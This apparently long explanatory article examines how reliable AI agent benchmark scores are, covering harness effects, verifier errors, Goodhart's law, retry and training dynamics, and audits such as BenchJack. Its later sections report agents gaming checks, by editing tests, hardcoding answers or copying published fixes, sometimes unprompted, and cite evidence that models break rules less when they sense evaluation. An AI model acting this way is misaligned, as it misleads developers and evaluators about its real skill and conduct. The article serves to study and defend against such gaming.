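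Changes in subject matter and wording can lower pass rates much more. In one of the studies they collected, agents passed 84.1% of diagnostic tasks about bearings but only 42.7% of tasks in the same format about motors. When the questions used the vaguer language of machine operators, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. Some of that second drop may reflect missing information rather than a weakness in the agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested paraphrases meant to preserve meaning. Most leading models' performance dropped little on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense, but several models did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search.

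Real work also comes with more history than a benchmark task does. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long series of interactions. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or repeated themselves, although they still had access to the information they needed.

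### The same model in a different harness

In the ARC Prize Foundation's September 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the model scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one with context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure for comparing models. The higher score may better predict results for a customer who will use those features, at least on puzzles of this kind.

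Differences between harnesses are usually much smaller on professional and coding tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, one model's pass rate varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's varied by 7.2 points across three. The pass rates of twelve models in the same harness spanned 16.8 points. Liu and Han object that most of these figures come from single runs. They cite an experiment in which ten repeated runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. An unknown part of the 4.9- and 7.2-point differences may therefore be noise.

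One study measured the noise by running seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Pass rates changed less, because tasks that went from fail to pass largely offset those that went from pass to fail. No harness was best for all the models.

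The harness did make a clear difference for some combinations of model and tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the easier tasks. A likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Hitting the limit ended 34 of its attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the easier ones.

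Scores also depended on the pairing of model and harness in other comparisons. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), switching from the general-purpose Inspect harness to one associated with the model's own family raised a DeepSeek model's score by 4.4 points but lowered a GLM model's by 6.8. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average in Claude Code, and Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below. Scores in another harness, OpenClaw, stayed close to each model's average.

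Two harnesses can also have similar pass rates but different verdicts on many cases. In *From Evidence to Action*, a Qwen model was run in two harnesses, and the verdicts differed on 134 of 570 cases. The model succeeded only in one harness on 75 of those cases and only in the other on 59, so the pass rates differed by less than three points. A company that switches harness may therefore see about the same success rate but different failures. Some of those changes would also have occurred if it had rerun the same harness.

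The ARC-AGI-3 result is consistent with the coding results, because a harness matters a great deal when it lacks something the model needs, such as a way to keep track of a long session, and much less when every harness being compared provides it. Liu and Han mention a case in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A buyer can't tell from a leaderboard whether their own setup has a similar limitation.

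### When an agent can tell that it is being tested

Benchmarks often look artificial, with invented customer names, small databases, and instructions tidier than a colleague would write. An agent that notices this might take more care than it would in ordinary use, or focus on working out what the checker tests for. Its pass rate would then describe only its behaviour in tests.

Models can recognise tests fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models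 now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

Recognising a test affects an agent's pass rate only if it changes what the agent does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models secretly break rules less often when they are more aware of being evaluated, and more often when they are less aware. This is a good reason to distrust a clean record on tests of conduct. It is much weaker evidence about tests of skill, since an agent that can't fix a bug still can't fix it when it suspects a test. The effect is most likely to distort benchmarks that score both conduct and skill, such as customer-service tasks where the agent must complete a request and follow company policy.

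### Do rankings survive?

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used data from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses to compare how well results on a subset of a benchmark's tasks predict agents' rankings and scores on the whole benchmark. The tests included agents with a harness that was new to the prediction method.

Predicted rankings held up better than predicted scores. Across five ways of splitting the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to as little as 0.54. On one web-browsing benchmark, predicted scores for agents with an unfamiliar harness were less accurate than giving every agent the average score, but the rank correlation was still above 0.90. These figures use the task-selection method that worked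 best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.91.

The advice is to run new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The hardest tasks were the least useful for ranking agents, because a task that nearly every agent fails gives little evidence of which agent is better.

This is evidence that a short test can replace a long one, but not that either predicts performance at work. The short test is part of the long one, and both results come from the same runs, so a lucky run or a faulty verifier affects both in the same direction. Even in the hardest of these tests, about 90% of pairs of agents came out in the right order, but many pairs on a leaderboard are far apart and easy to rank, while a buyer is usually choosing between closely ranked agents near the top.

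Rankings carried over much less well in the industrial competition. The rank correlation between the public leaderboard and the hidden evaluation was 0.69 for the 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 teams on the execution track. The execution figure is close to useless on its own because its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. On the planning track, the 20 teams had only eight distinct public scores, so many were tied or nearly tied.

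Patel and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of by average score. They propose three tests of whether a ranking transfers: scenarios held out from the same benchmark, a type of equipment left out of the ranking, and reworded or cluttered versions of the same requests. A correlation describes a whole leaderboard and not a single agent, so they also suggest a score for each agent,

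$$PV = \alpha\,\bar Y - \beta\,\sigma - \gamma\,\text{IQR},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the agent's average result, $\sigma$ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and IQR is the spread of its results across scenarios (the distance between the upper and lower quartiles).

Patel and colleagues haven't tested whether their new ranking transfers better than the old one, and they haven't chosen the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ or settled on the form of the equation. They did specify in advance which results would refute their position. One is a rank correlation of 0.85 or more on at least two of the three tests, which would mean that ordinary rankings already transfer well. All three tests use a single industrial benchmark, and Patel and colleagues have no data linking any ranking to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often operators override the agent. Computing $\sigma$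 also requires results on new tasks, and an evaluator who has those could rank the agents by those results instead.

### A ranking that reverses after correction

Verifier errors can reverse a ranking if they differ between agents. Suppose agent A passes 62% of tasks and agent B passes 58%. The verifier accepts 95% of correct work from both, but it accepts 25% of A's wrong work and only 5% of B's. The earlier correction for known verifier errors then gives true success rates of

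$$p_A = \frac{0.62-0.25}{0.95-0.25} \approx 53\%, \qquad p_B = \frac{0.58-0.05}{0.95-0.05} \approx 59\%.$$

Per 100 tasks, agent A has about 50 correct passes and 12 false ones, while agent B has 56 correct passes and two false ones. B therefore trails A by four points on the leaderboard, although it correctly solves about six more tasks.

A smaller difference in error rates can also reverse the order. If the verifier accepts 5% of B's wrong work, it only has to accept more than about 15% of A's. In the robot audit by Song and colleagues, a verifier's error rates differed between models by more than that, but the score gaps were mostly large enough to preserve the order.

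Chance alone could also produce a four-point lead. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of single runs on 445 tasks will detect a true difference of about five points only four times in five, and many benchmarks have far fewer tasks. Rerunning both agents would show whether A's lead is stable, but not that it consists of false passes, because the verifier would keep accepting the same kinds of wrong work.

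## What happens to a pass rate once it is optimised?

Most of the verifier errors measured so far come from attempts that nobody had selected for passing. In practice, harnesses retry until the tests pass, training reinforces whatever passed, and developers publish the version with the best score. All three select for passing attempts, including false passes.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but have different remedies.

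### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a company tests many agents and picks the one with the highest pass rate, the winner is probably good but probably also lucky. Suppose true success rates and luck are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_G$ and $V_\varepsilon$, and luck averages zero. The winner's expected true lead over the average agent is then

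$$\text{observed lead} \times \frac{V_G}{V_G+V_\varepsilon}.$$

If true pass rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and luck has a standard deviation of 3, an agent that scores 10 points above average has a true rate about 6.4 points above it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every imperfect measure exaggerates high scores in this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this is also the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the amount to subtract. In this simple model, the top scorer is still the best choice.

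Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes attempts outside the range in which the measure worked. Suppose a verifier for research reports gives marks for each source cited. Among ordinary reports, the ones with more sources may well be better. An agent optimised for this verifier might cite 200 sources it has barely used. Ordinary reports cite far fewer, so they provide no evidence about whether the relationship still holds at that number.

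Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure without changing whatever linked it to the goal. Agents that understand a bug tend to fix it and explain the fix in a comment. If the verifier gives credit for the comment, a developer can raise the score by telling the agent to always write one, but the agent won't understand any more bugs than before.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goal. In the classic story, a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests could rewrite the test file or return the expected values only for the tested inputs. Many benchmarks allow this. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models to cheat and confirmed exploits on 22% of 1,860 tasks.

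### Trying again until something passes

The simplest way to optimise a pass rate is to keep trying. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a hard task on each try, and the verifier accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. In the earlier notation, $p = 0.02$, $s = 1$ and $f = 0.10$. One try passes with probability

$$q = ps + (1-p)f = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10 = 11.8\%,$$

and at least one of $N$ tries passes with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, which is 91.9% for 20 tries.

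If the verifier accepts the first try, that answer is correct with probability $ps/q$, or about 17%. The agent makes a second try only if the verifier rejected the first, but the rejection changes nothing about the task, the agent or the verifier. An answer accepted on the second try is therefore also correct 17% of the time, and so is one accepted on the twentieth. Adding up the tries gives the chance that the agent ends with a correct accepted answer:

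$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-q)^{k-1}ps = \frac{ps}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right).$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that generates all $N$ answers and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts.

| Tries allowed | Task passes | Accepted answer is correct | Accepted answer is wrong | At least one correct answer in $N$ tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 2.0% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
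| 5 | 46.6% | 7.9% | 38.7% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 91.9% | 15.6% | 76.3% | 33.2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 86.7% |

Retrying raises the chance of ending with a correct answer from 2% to almost 17% here, but more tries can't raise it any further. With a perfect verifier, the agent would have reached the figures in the last column.

As an agent gets more tries at each task, the share of accepted answers that are correct stays constant within a single task but falls across a whole benchmark. The agent solves easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries are mostly on hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this decline on short Python problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which answers were correct.

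Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B as having an 87% chance per try of answering correctly on the 58% of problems that are easy, and a 13% chance on the rest, which are hard. The tests accept every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Answers accepted on the first try are then correct 84% of the time, those accepted on the second 58%, and those accepted on the third 42%. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the third try isn't worth making even if computing is free. If a false pass does four times as much harm, the best number of tries is five or fewer for all four models they examine. If the harm is great enough, the best number is zero.

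The ceiling also limits how far retries can make up for a weaker model. If a strong model solves 85% of problems on its first try, and only 80% of a weak model's accepted answers are correct, no number of retries will bring the weak model up to 85%. Stroebl and colleagues found several such pairs of models. Their models are old, the problems are much smaller than an agent's usual tasks, and the effect came largely from problems with poor tests, but the algebra holds for any verifier that accepts some wrong work.

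Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of accepted answers are wrong when the model is weaker. On the same kind of data, Iyengar found that a larger share of wrong answers are accepted when the model is stronger, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models give fewer wrong answers. If the strong model answers 90 of 100 problems correctly, about three of its 10 wrong answers pass, so 3% of its passes are false. If the weak model answers 10 correctly, about 1.4 of its 90 wrong answers pass, so 12% of its passes are false. Error rates measured on an old model can therefore be badly wrong for its successor, as in the robot audit.

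Repeating the check raises the ceiling only if the verifier's mistakes vary, and a deterministic test gives the same verdict every time. Iyengar also took the majority verdict of nine calls to LLM judges, with each call going to one of eight judges at random. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It made almost no difference on a set of mathematics problems, because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

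### Overoptimisation curves

Retrying leaves the agent unchanged, but reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can also change the mix of correct and false passes.

The classic measurements come from an earlier generation of language models and a different kind of verifier, a reward model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers optimised language models to score highly on this predicted preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far this optimisation could go before people stopped liking the results. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimised a language model against a proxy, and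 scored its outputs with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, which is a standard measure of how different their outputs are. When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

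$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly it later curves downward. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

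Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. Larger language models scored higher but didn't overoptimise noticeably more. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers were unlike those the proxy had learned from. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that the curves might not hold once models were capable of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

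These formulas show that a score can keep rising after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. They can't predict when an agent's real success will peak under training against unit tests, because unit tests are not a learned approximation of human taste. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains mathematically when to expect quality to fall as the score rises. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, optimising it yields a smaller real gain than the score suggests but does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, the highest-scoring results can be worse than those with moderate scores. A verifier makes such an error when it gives an agent full marks for deleting the tests.

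### Training on noisy verifiers

Developers now often train agents with the same kind of programmed check that benchmarks use, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Whether the check's mistakes do lasting damage depends mostly on whether they are random.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the verifier's errors as random. A correct answer earns a reward with probability $s$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, so a correct answer earns $s-f$ more on average. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model learns if $s-f$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, the model still gets 85% of the signal, so the noise mostly slows training. Cai and colleagues also developed corrections based on the error rates, which improved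 the trained models.

A model can learn to exploit systematic scoring errors but not random ones, because nothing it does makes random errors more likely. Suppose an agent tries to solve the task on 98% of its attempts and passes 40% of those, always with a correct solution. On the other 2%, it writes code that recognises the test inputs, which solves nothing but passes 95% of the time. Training favours this trick because it passes more often. If the trick takes over completely, the pass rate rises to 95% and real success falls to zero.

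This verifier would have scored very well in an audit before training. It accepts all correct work and, because the trick is still rare, only about 3% of wrong work, so $s-f$ is 0.97. These average error rates don't show whether a single trick works repeatedly. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that audits of false passes generally don't measure this. It adds that the success of corrections doesn't show that training without them is safe.

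How common hacks are at the start of training also matters. In a simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance rose in every case, but correctness also rose throughout only when the initial share of hacks was 0.1. At 0.3, correctness eventually began to fall, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. *Wrong the Same Way* cites a finding that hacking demonstrations need to make up only about 1% of a model's earlier fine-tuning data to prime it to hack in later reinforcement learning.

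Evidence from naturally flawed tests is more reassuring. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that trained three model families using test suites that accepted some wrong code. The share of false passes drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the others, even after training for twice as long. However, close to half of the reward that leaked through these tests went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance by analysing the code. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit those tasks.

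False fails can distort training as well. If hidden tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention, as in the pylint example, a model earns the reward only when it guesses or remembers the name. Training on many such tasks would reward memorising the projects' published code, and pass rates could rise on old tasks without any improvement on new ones.

### Selection by developers

A developer can also optimise a pass rate without training anything, by choosing which scores to publish. Suppose scores from identical runs of an agent have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, in line with the spreads over ten runs that Liu and Han cite. If a developer tries ten equally good variants of a harness and reports the best score, that score will on average be about 2.3 points too high, or about 3.8 points with 100 variants. This is regressional Goodhart, and the developer can correct it by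 rerunning the top-scoring variant and reporting the new score. Readers can't correct for it themselves unless they know how many variants the developer tried.

Rerunning the benchmark doesn't help if the winning variant suits that benchmark's particular tasks. For example, an instruction to look for a certain kind of bug may raise the score only because that bug is common in the benchmark. To check for this, a developer has to test the variant on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this when they let a model propose improvements to their system for generating verifiers. They rejected edits that named a task or a benchmark, and kept an edit only if it also improved results on a separate set of validation tasks. They kept only four edits over 32 rounds. More edits might have looked like improvements if they had been selected on the benchmark alone.

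A score in the maker's own harness can be relevant to customers who will use that harness, as in the ARC-AGI-3 case. But comparing that score with a rival's score in a basic harness is unfair, particularly if the maker tried twenty configurations and ran the rival once.

Developers may also train models on tasks in the same format as a popular benchmark. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that this makes models improve faster at resolving issues in public repositories than at tasks like building a feature from a company's own libraries. The article is an opinion piece without data, and METR's evidence that the gap is growing was weak. Still, the effect is plausible, and it could occur even without leaked solutions or a faulty verifier.

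Microsoft recommends using public scores to rule out weak models and comparing the rest on five to ten of the user's own tasks. That is enough to detect a large difference, but not much more. On ten tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 60% has a more than one-in-five chance of matching or beating an agent with a rate of 80%.

### When optimising a check improves the real skill

Optimisation works well when the only practical way to pass is to do the task. If the verifier never accepts wrong work, $f$ is zero, and 100 tries at the hard task in the example would give a correct answer 87% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers as verifiers of this kind, because any proof they accept is valid. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

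Most checks on agents' work are flawed, but they don't have to be perfect. Random errors are tolerable as long as the verifier accepts correct work clearly more often than wrong work. Systematic false passes must be rare and hard for the agent to discover, and the tasks must be varied enough that no trick works on many of them. The experiment with leaky test suites suggests that ordinary, mediocre tests can meet these conditions, at least for a while.

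It also helps to stop early or to replace the verifier as the agent changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score improved at first. They calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. They hadn't tested that assumption. New rounds would reduce the damage from extremal Goodhart but not the loss from noise.

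To know whether the skill is improving, developers need a second check that plays no part in the optimisation. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed their own findings if they had used the original tests both to select answers and to grade them. Suppose training raises an agent's pass rate from 50% to 80%. If the share of attempts that pass both the original tests and a stricter hidden check rises from 45% to 72%, then nine tenths of passes still satisfy the hidden check, and the improvement is probably real. If that share rises only from 45% to 48%, almost all of the gain consists of false passes. Developers need a new hidden check once they start choosing models by their results on the current one.

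## How often do agents game the checks, and can checks be hardened?

An agent games a check when it passes without doing the intended task. Almost every popular agent benchmark has flaws that make this possible. Having such flaws is different from how often agents succeed when told to cheat, or how often they cheat without being told to. On one coding benchmark, individual models cheated unprompted on between 0% and 73% of the tasks they passed. A flaw that no agent exploits doesn't distort the scores, but the next model may exploit it.

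### Flaws that make gaming possible

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. BenchJack reads a benchmark's evaluation code, lists its flaws, and tries to build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit must go through the official evaluation and use only the information and actions available to a model during a test.

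The researchers ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. It found at least one major flaw in each and 219 flaws in total. On nine of the ten, its exploits passed nearly every task. Several kinds of flaw recur:

- shared workspace: the agent and the verifier run in the same environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading;
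- exposed answers: the agent can reach the reference solution in a local file or on the web;
- misplaced trust: the verifier executes something the agent submitted, or relies on a report that the agent could have altered;
- weak matching: the verifier accepts an answer that merely resembles the right one.

A count of flaws doesn't show how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. For example, one shared workspace can matter more than dozens of badly written tests.

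These results describe a worst case. BenchJack analyzes the evaluation code and is built only to get a high score, whereas an agent in an ordinary test usually sees only the task and its environment. An exploit that passes every task doesn't show that any published score is false.

### Agents that cheat on request

In their audit, Zeng and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task without solving it. The models could not see the verifier's code. They passed 4,848 times, and an LLM judge classified 75% of these passes as hacks and the rest as legitimate solutions. The judge found hacks in 409 of 1,860 environments (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found them in 47 of 89 (53%). The researchers checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had found a hack and agreed with it on all of them.

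The rate of gaming depends on what the attacker knows and how capable it is. BenchJack, which could read the verifier, gamed nearly all of Terminal-Bench. In a later experiment by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 couldn't read the verifier but still gamed 87% of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three attempts. The 22% is therefore a lower bound on the share of environments an agent could game.

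### Agents that cheat unasked

Auditors look for unprompted gaming in the traces, or records, of ordinary runs. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. Their detector, HackDetect, uses a language model to check whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. It can also flag traces in which the grader gave undeserved credit even though the agent did nothing strategic.

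HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) from Frontier Science, a set of scientific questions, and 24 of 36 (66.7%) from AutoLab. It flagged at most 21.7% of traces in any other set, and none in five of them. Frontier Science supplied about three quarters of all flagged traces, mostly because agents had found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. Outside Frontier Science, the detector flagged about 5% of traces. The 5% isn't a typical rate either, because five of the sets contained only traces the researchers had already picked out as suspicious.

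To measure the detector's accuracy, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science traces by hand. The detector flagged 31 of these, and 29 of the 31 really were copied, a precision of 0.94. The sample contained 38 copied traces in total, so recall was 0.76. If those rates hold for all 494 traces, about 20 of the 331 flagged traces are false alarms, the detector missed nearly 100 copied ones, and the true share of copied traces is about 82%. But 53 traces from one benchmark are little evidence of the detector's accuracy on coding tasks, where shortcuts look different.

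Copying from a paper may not be cheating either, if the agent was allowed to search the web. Shao and colleagues count it because the score no longer measures the intended skill. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, use a stricter definition. They count a violation only if the transcript shows a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. They applied this test to 3,810 passing runs, and their results for SWE-Bench Pro differ greatly between models:

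| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Violations rose steeply at both companies, then fell in each company's newest model. Selection could explain part of the fall, since a model that stops cheating may fail the task, which then drops out of the count. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 (67%), so selection explains little of the difference. However, the models had different access to the web and to project histories, so the cause could be better behaviour, fewer opportunities to cheat, or both.

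The type of task matters as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed the checks at a rate of 68% on SWE-Bench Pro but 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports 105 unprompted hacks in 646 sessions, with each of 17 models attempting each of 38 tasks once. The rate was 30.5% on tasks involving a research pipeline and 2.9% on the others.

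### Earlier evidence from 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried to alter tests or scoring code, or to access an answer that the verifier used. Luo and colleagues cite METR's reward-hacking rates for OpenAI's o3 model as 30.4% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 0.7% on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because agents could see the scoring function there.

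Telling a model not to cheat did little to stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for a case in which the model gamed the check 80% of the time. The rate stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only the methods the designer had probably intended. The model is old, but the results show that such instructions can't replace a sound verifier.

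ImpossibleBench (Luo et al., 2025) avoids the difficulty of judging transcripts. Its tasks have tests that contradict the written instructions, so no honest solution can pass, and the pass rate is the gaming rate. The situation is artificial, though, and an agent might reasonably take the tests as the better guide to what the user wants.

According to Rogero, more capable models gamed ImpossibleBench more often, except for Claude models. SpecBench, which compares results on visible and hidden tests, found less gaming among more capable models. This evidence doesn't support a general rule that gaming increases with ability, and the sharp drop in gaming among the newest models is another reason to doubt that rule.

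### How much gaming inflates a score

A gamed pass inflates the score only if the agent would otherwise have failed. Shao and colleagues define the inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where the first score includes the shortcut and the second comes from the same task without it. They had suitable comparisons for five cases, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the inflation ranged from about 0.45 to 1.00. At the low end, Frontier Science runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, against 0.403 for the others. At the high end, a grader had given full marks to an empty submission.

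These differences come from cases the researchers already knew to be distorted, so subtracting them from a leaderboard score would overcorrect. If 5% of attempts are inflated by 0.8 and the rest are not inflated, the benchmark's average is only four points too high.

Rerunning an entire benchmark without the shortcut gives a more useful estimate. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, did this for SWE-Bench Pro. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that an automated auditor judged Claude Opus 4.8 to have retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

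The drop is much smaller than the share of gamed passes. About 55 of the original 87 points came from retrieved fixes. If the other 32 were unaffected, the agent honestly earned about 41 of those 55 points in the rerun, so it had often looked up solutions it could have worked out. Some of the drop may also come from overly strict tests rather than a lack of skill. SWE-Bench Pro has many such tests, and an agent that can read the published fix learns the details those tests require.

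Even so, the shortcuts distorted comparisons between models. Jain reports that, with access to the history and the web, the best Opus score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 76.3% for version 4.6 to 91.2% for version 4.8. Under the restrictions, it rose only from 76.1% to 82.0%, which removed about 60% of the gain. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, led Opus 4.6 by about three points without the restrictions and trailed it by more than four with them. Cursor has an interest in promoting its private benchmark, but this result is more credible because it makes Cursor's own model look worse.

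### One model with three time horizons

The treatment of cheating can matter more than anything else in a capability estimate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

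| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the agent couldn't have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes the agent could have, or that cheating is itself the ability we want to measure. Discarding cheating attempts assumes the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. In this case, discarding them also left several of the most informative long tasks without any data.

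The curve that METR fits makes these choices especially important. If a model succeeds with probability $P$ on tasks of length $t$, the logistic curve described earlier gives a horizon of

$$h = t\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and an agent attempts many eight-hour tasks. It solves 55% of them honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the other 15%. Its horizon is about 12 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 108 hours if the evaluator discards them, and 257 hours if they count as successes. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the success rate by 30 points and multiplies the horizon by more than twenty. These hypothetical horizons are roughly as far apart as METR's estimates.

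The real estimates also depend on very few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

### How to harden a verifier

Blocking one exploit often isn't enough to stop agents from gaming a benchmark. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but the share of tasks that BenchJack could game fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had better designs, with features such as strong isolation. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could game less than 10% of their tasks, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. The patches mostly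 failed where the agent and the verifier shared an environment, because the flaw was in the design.

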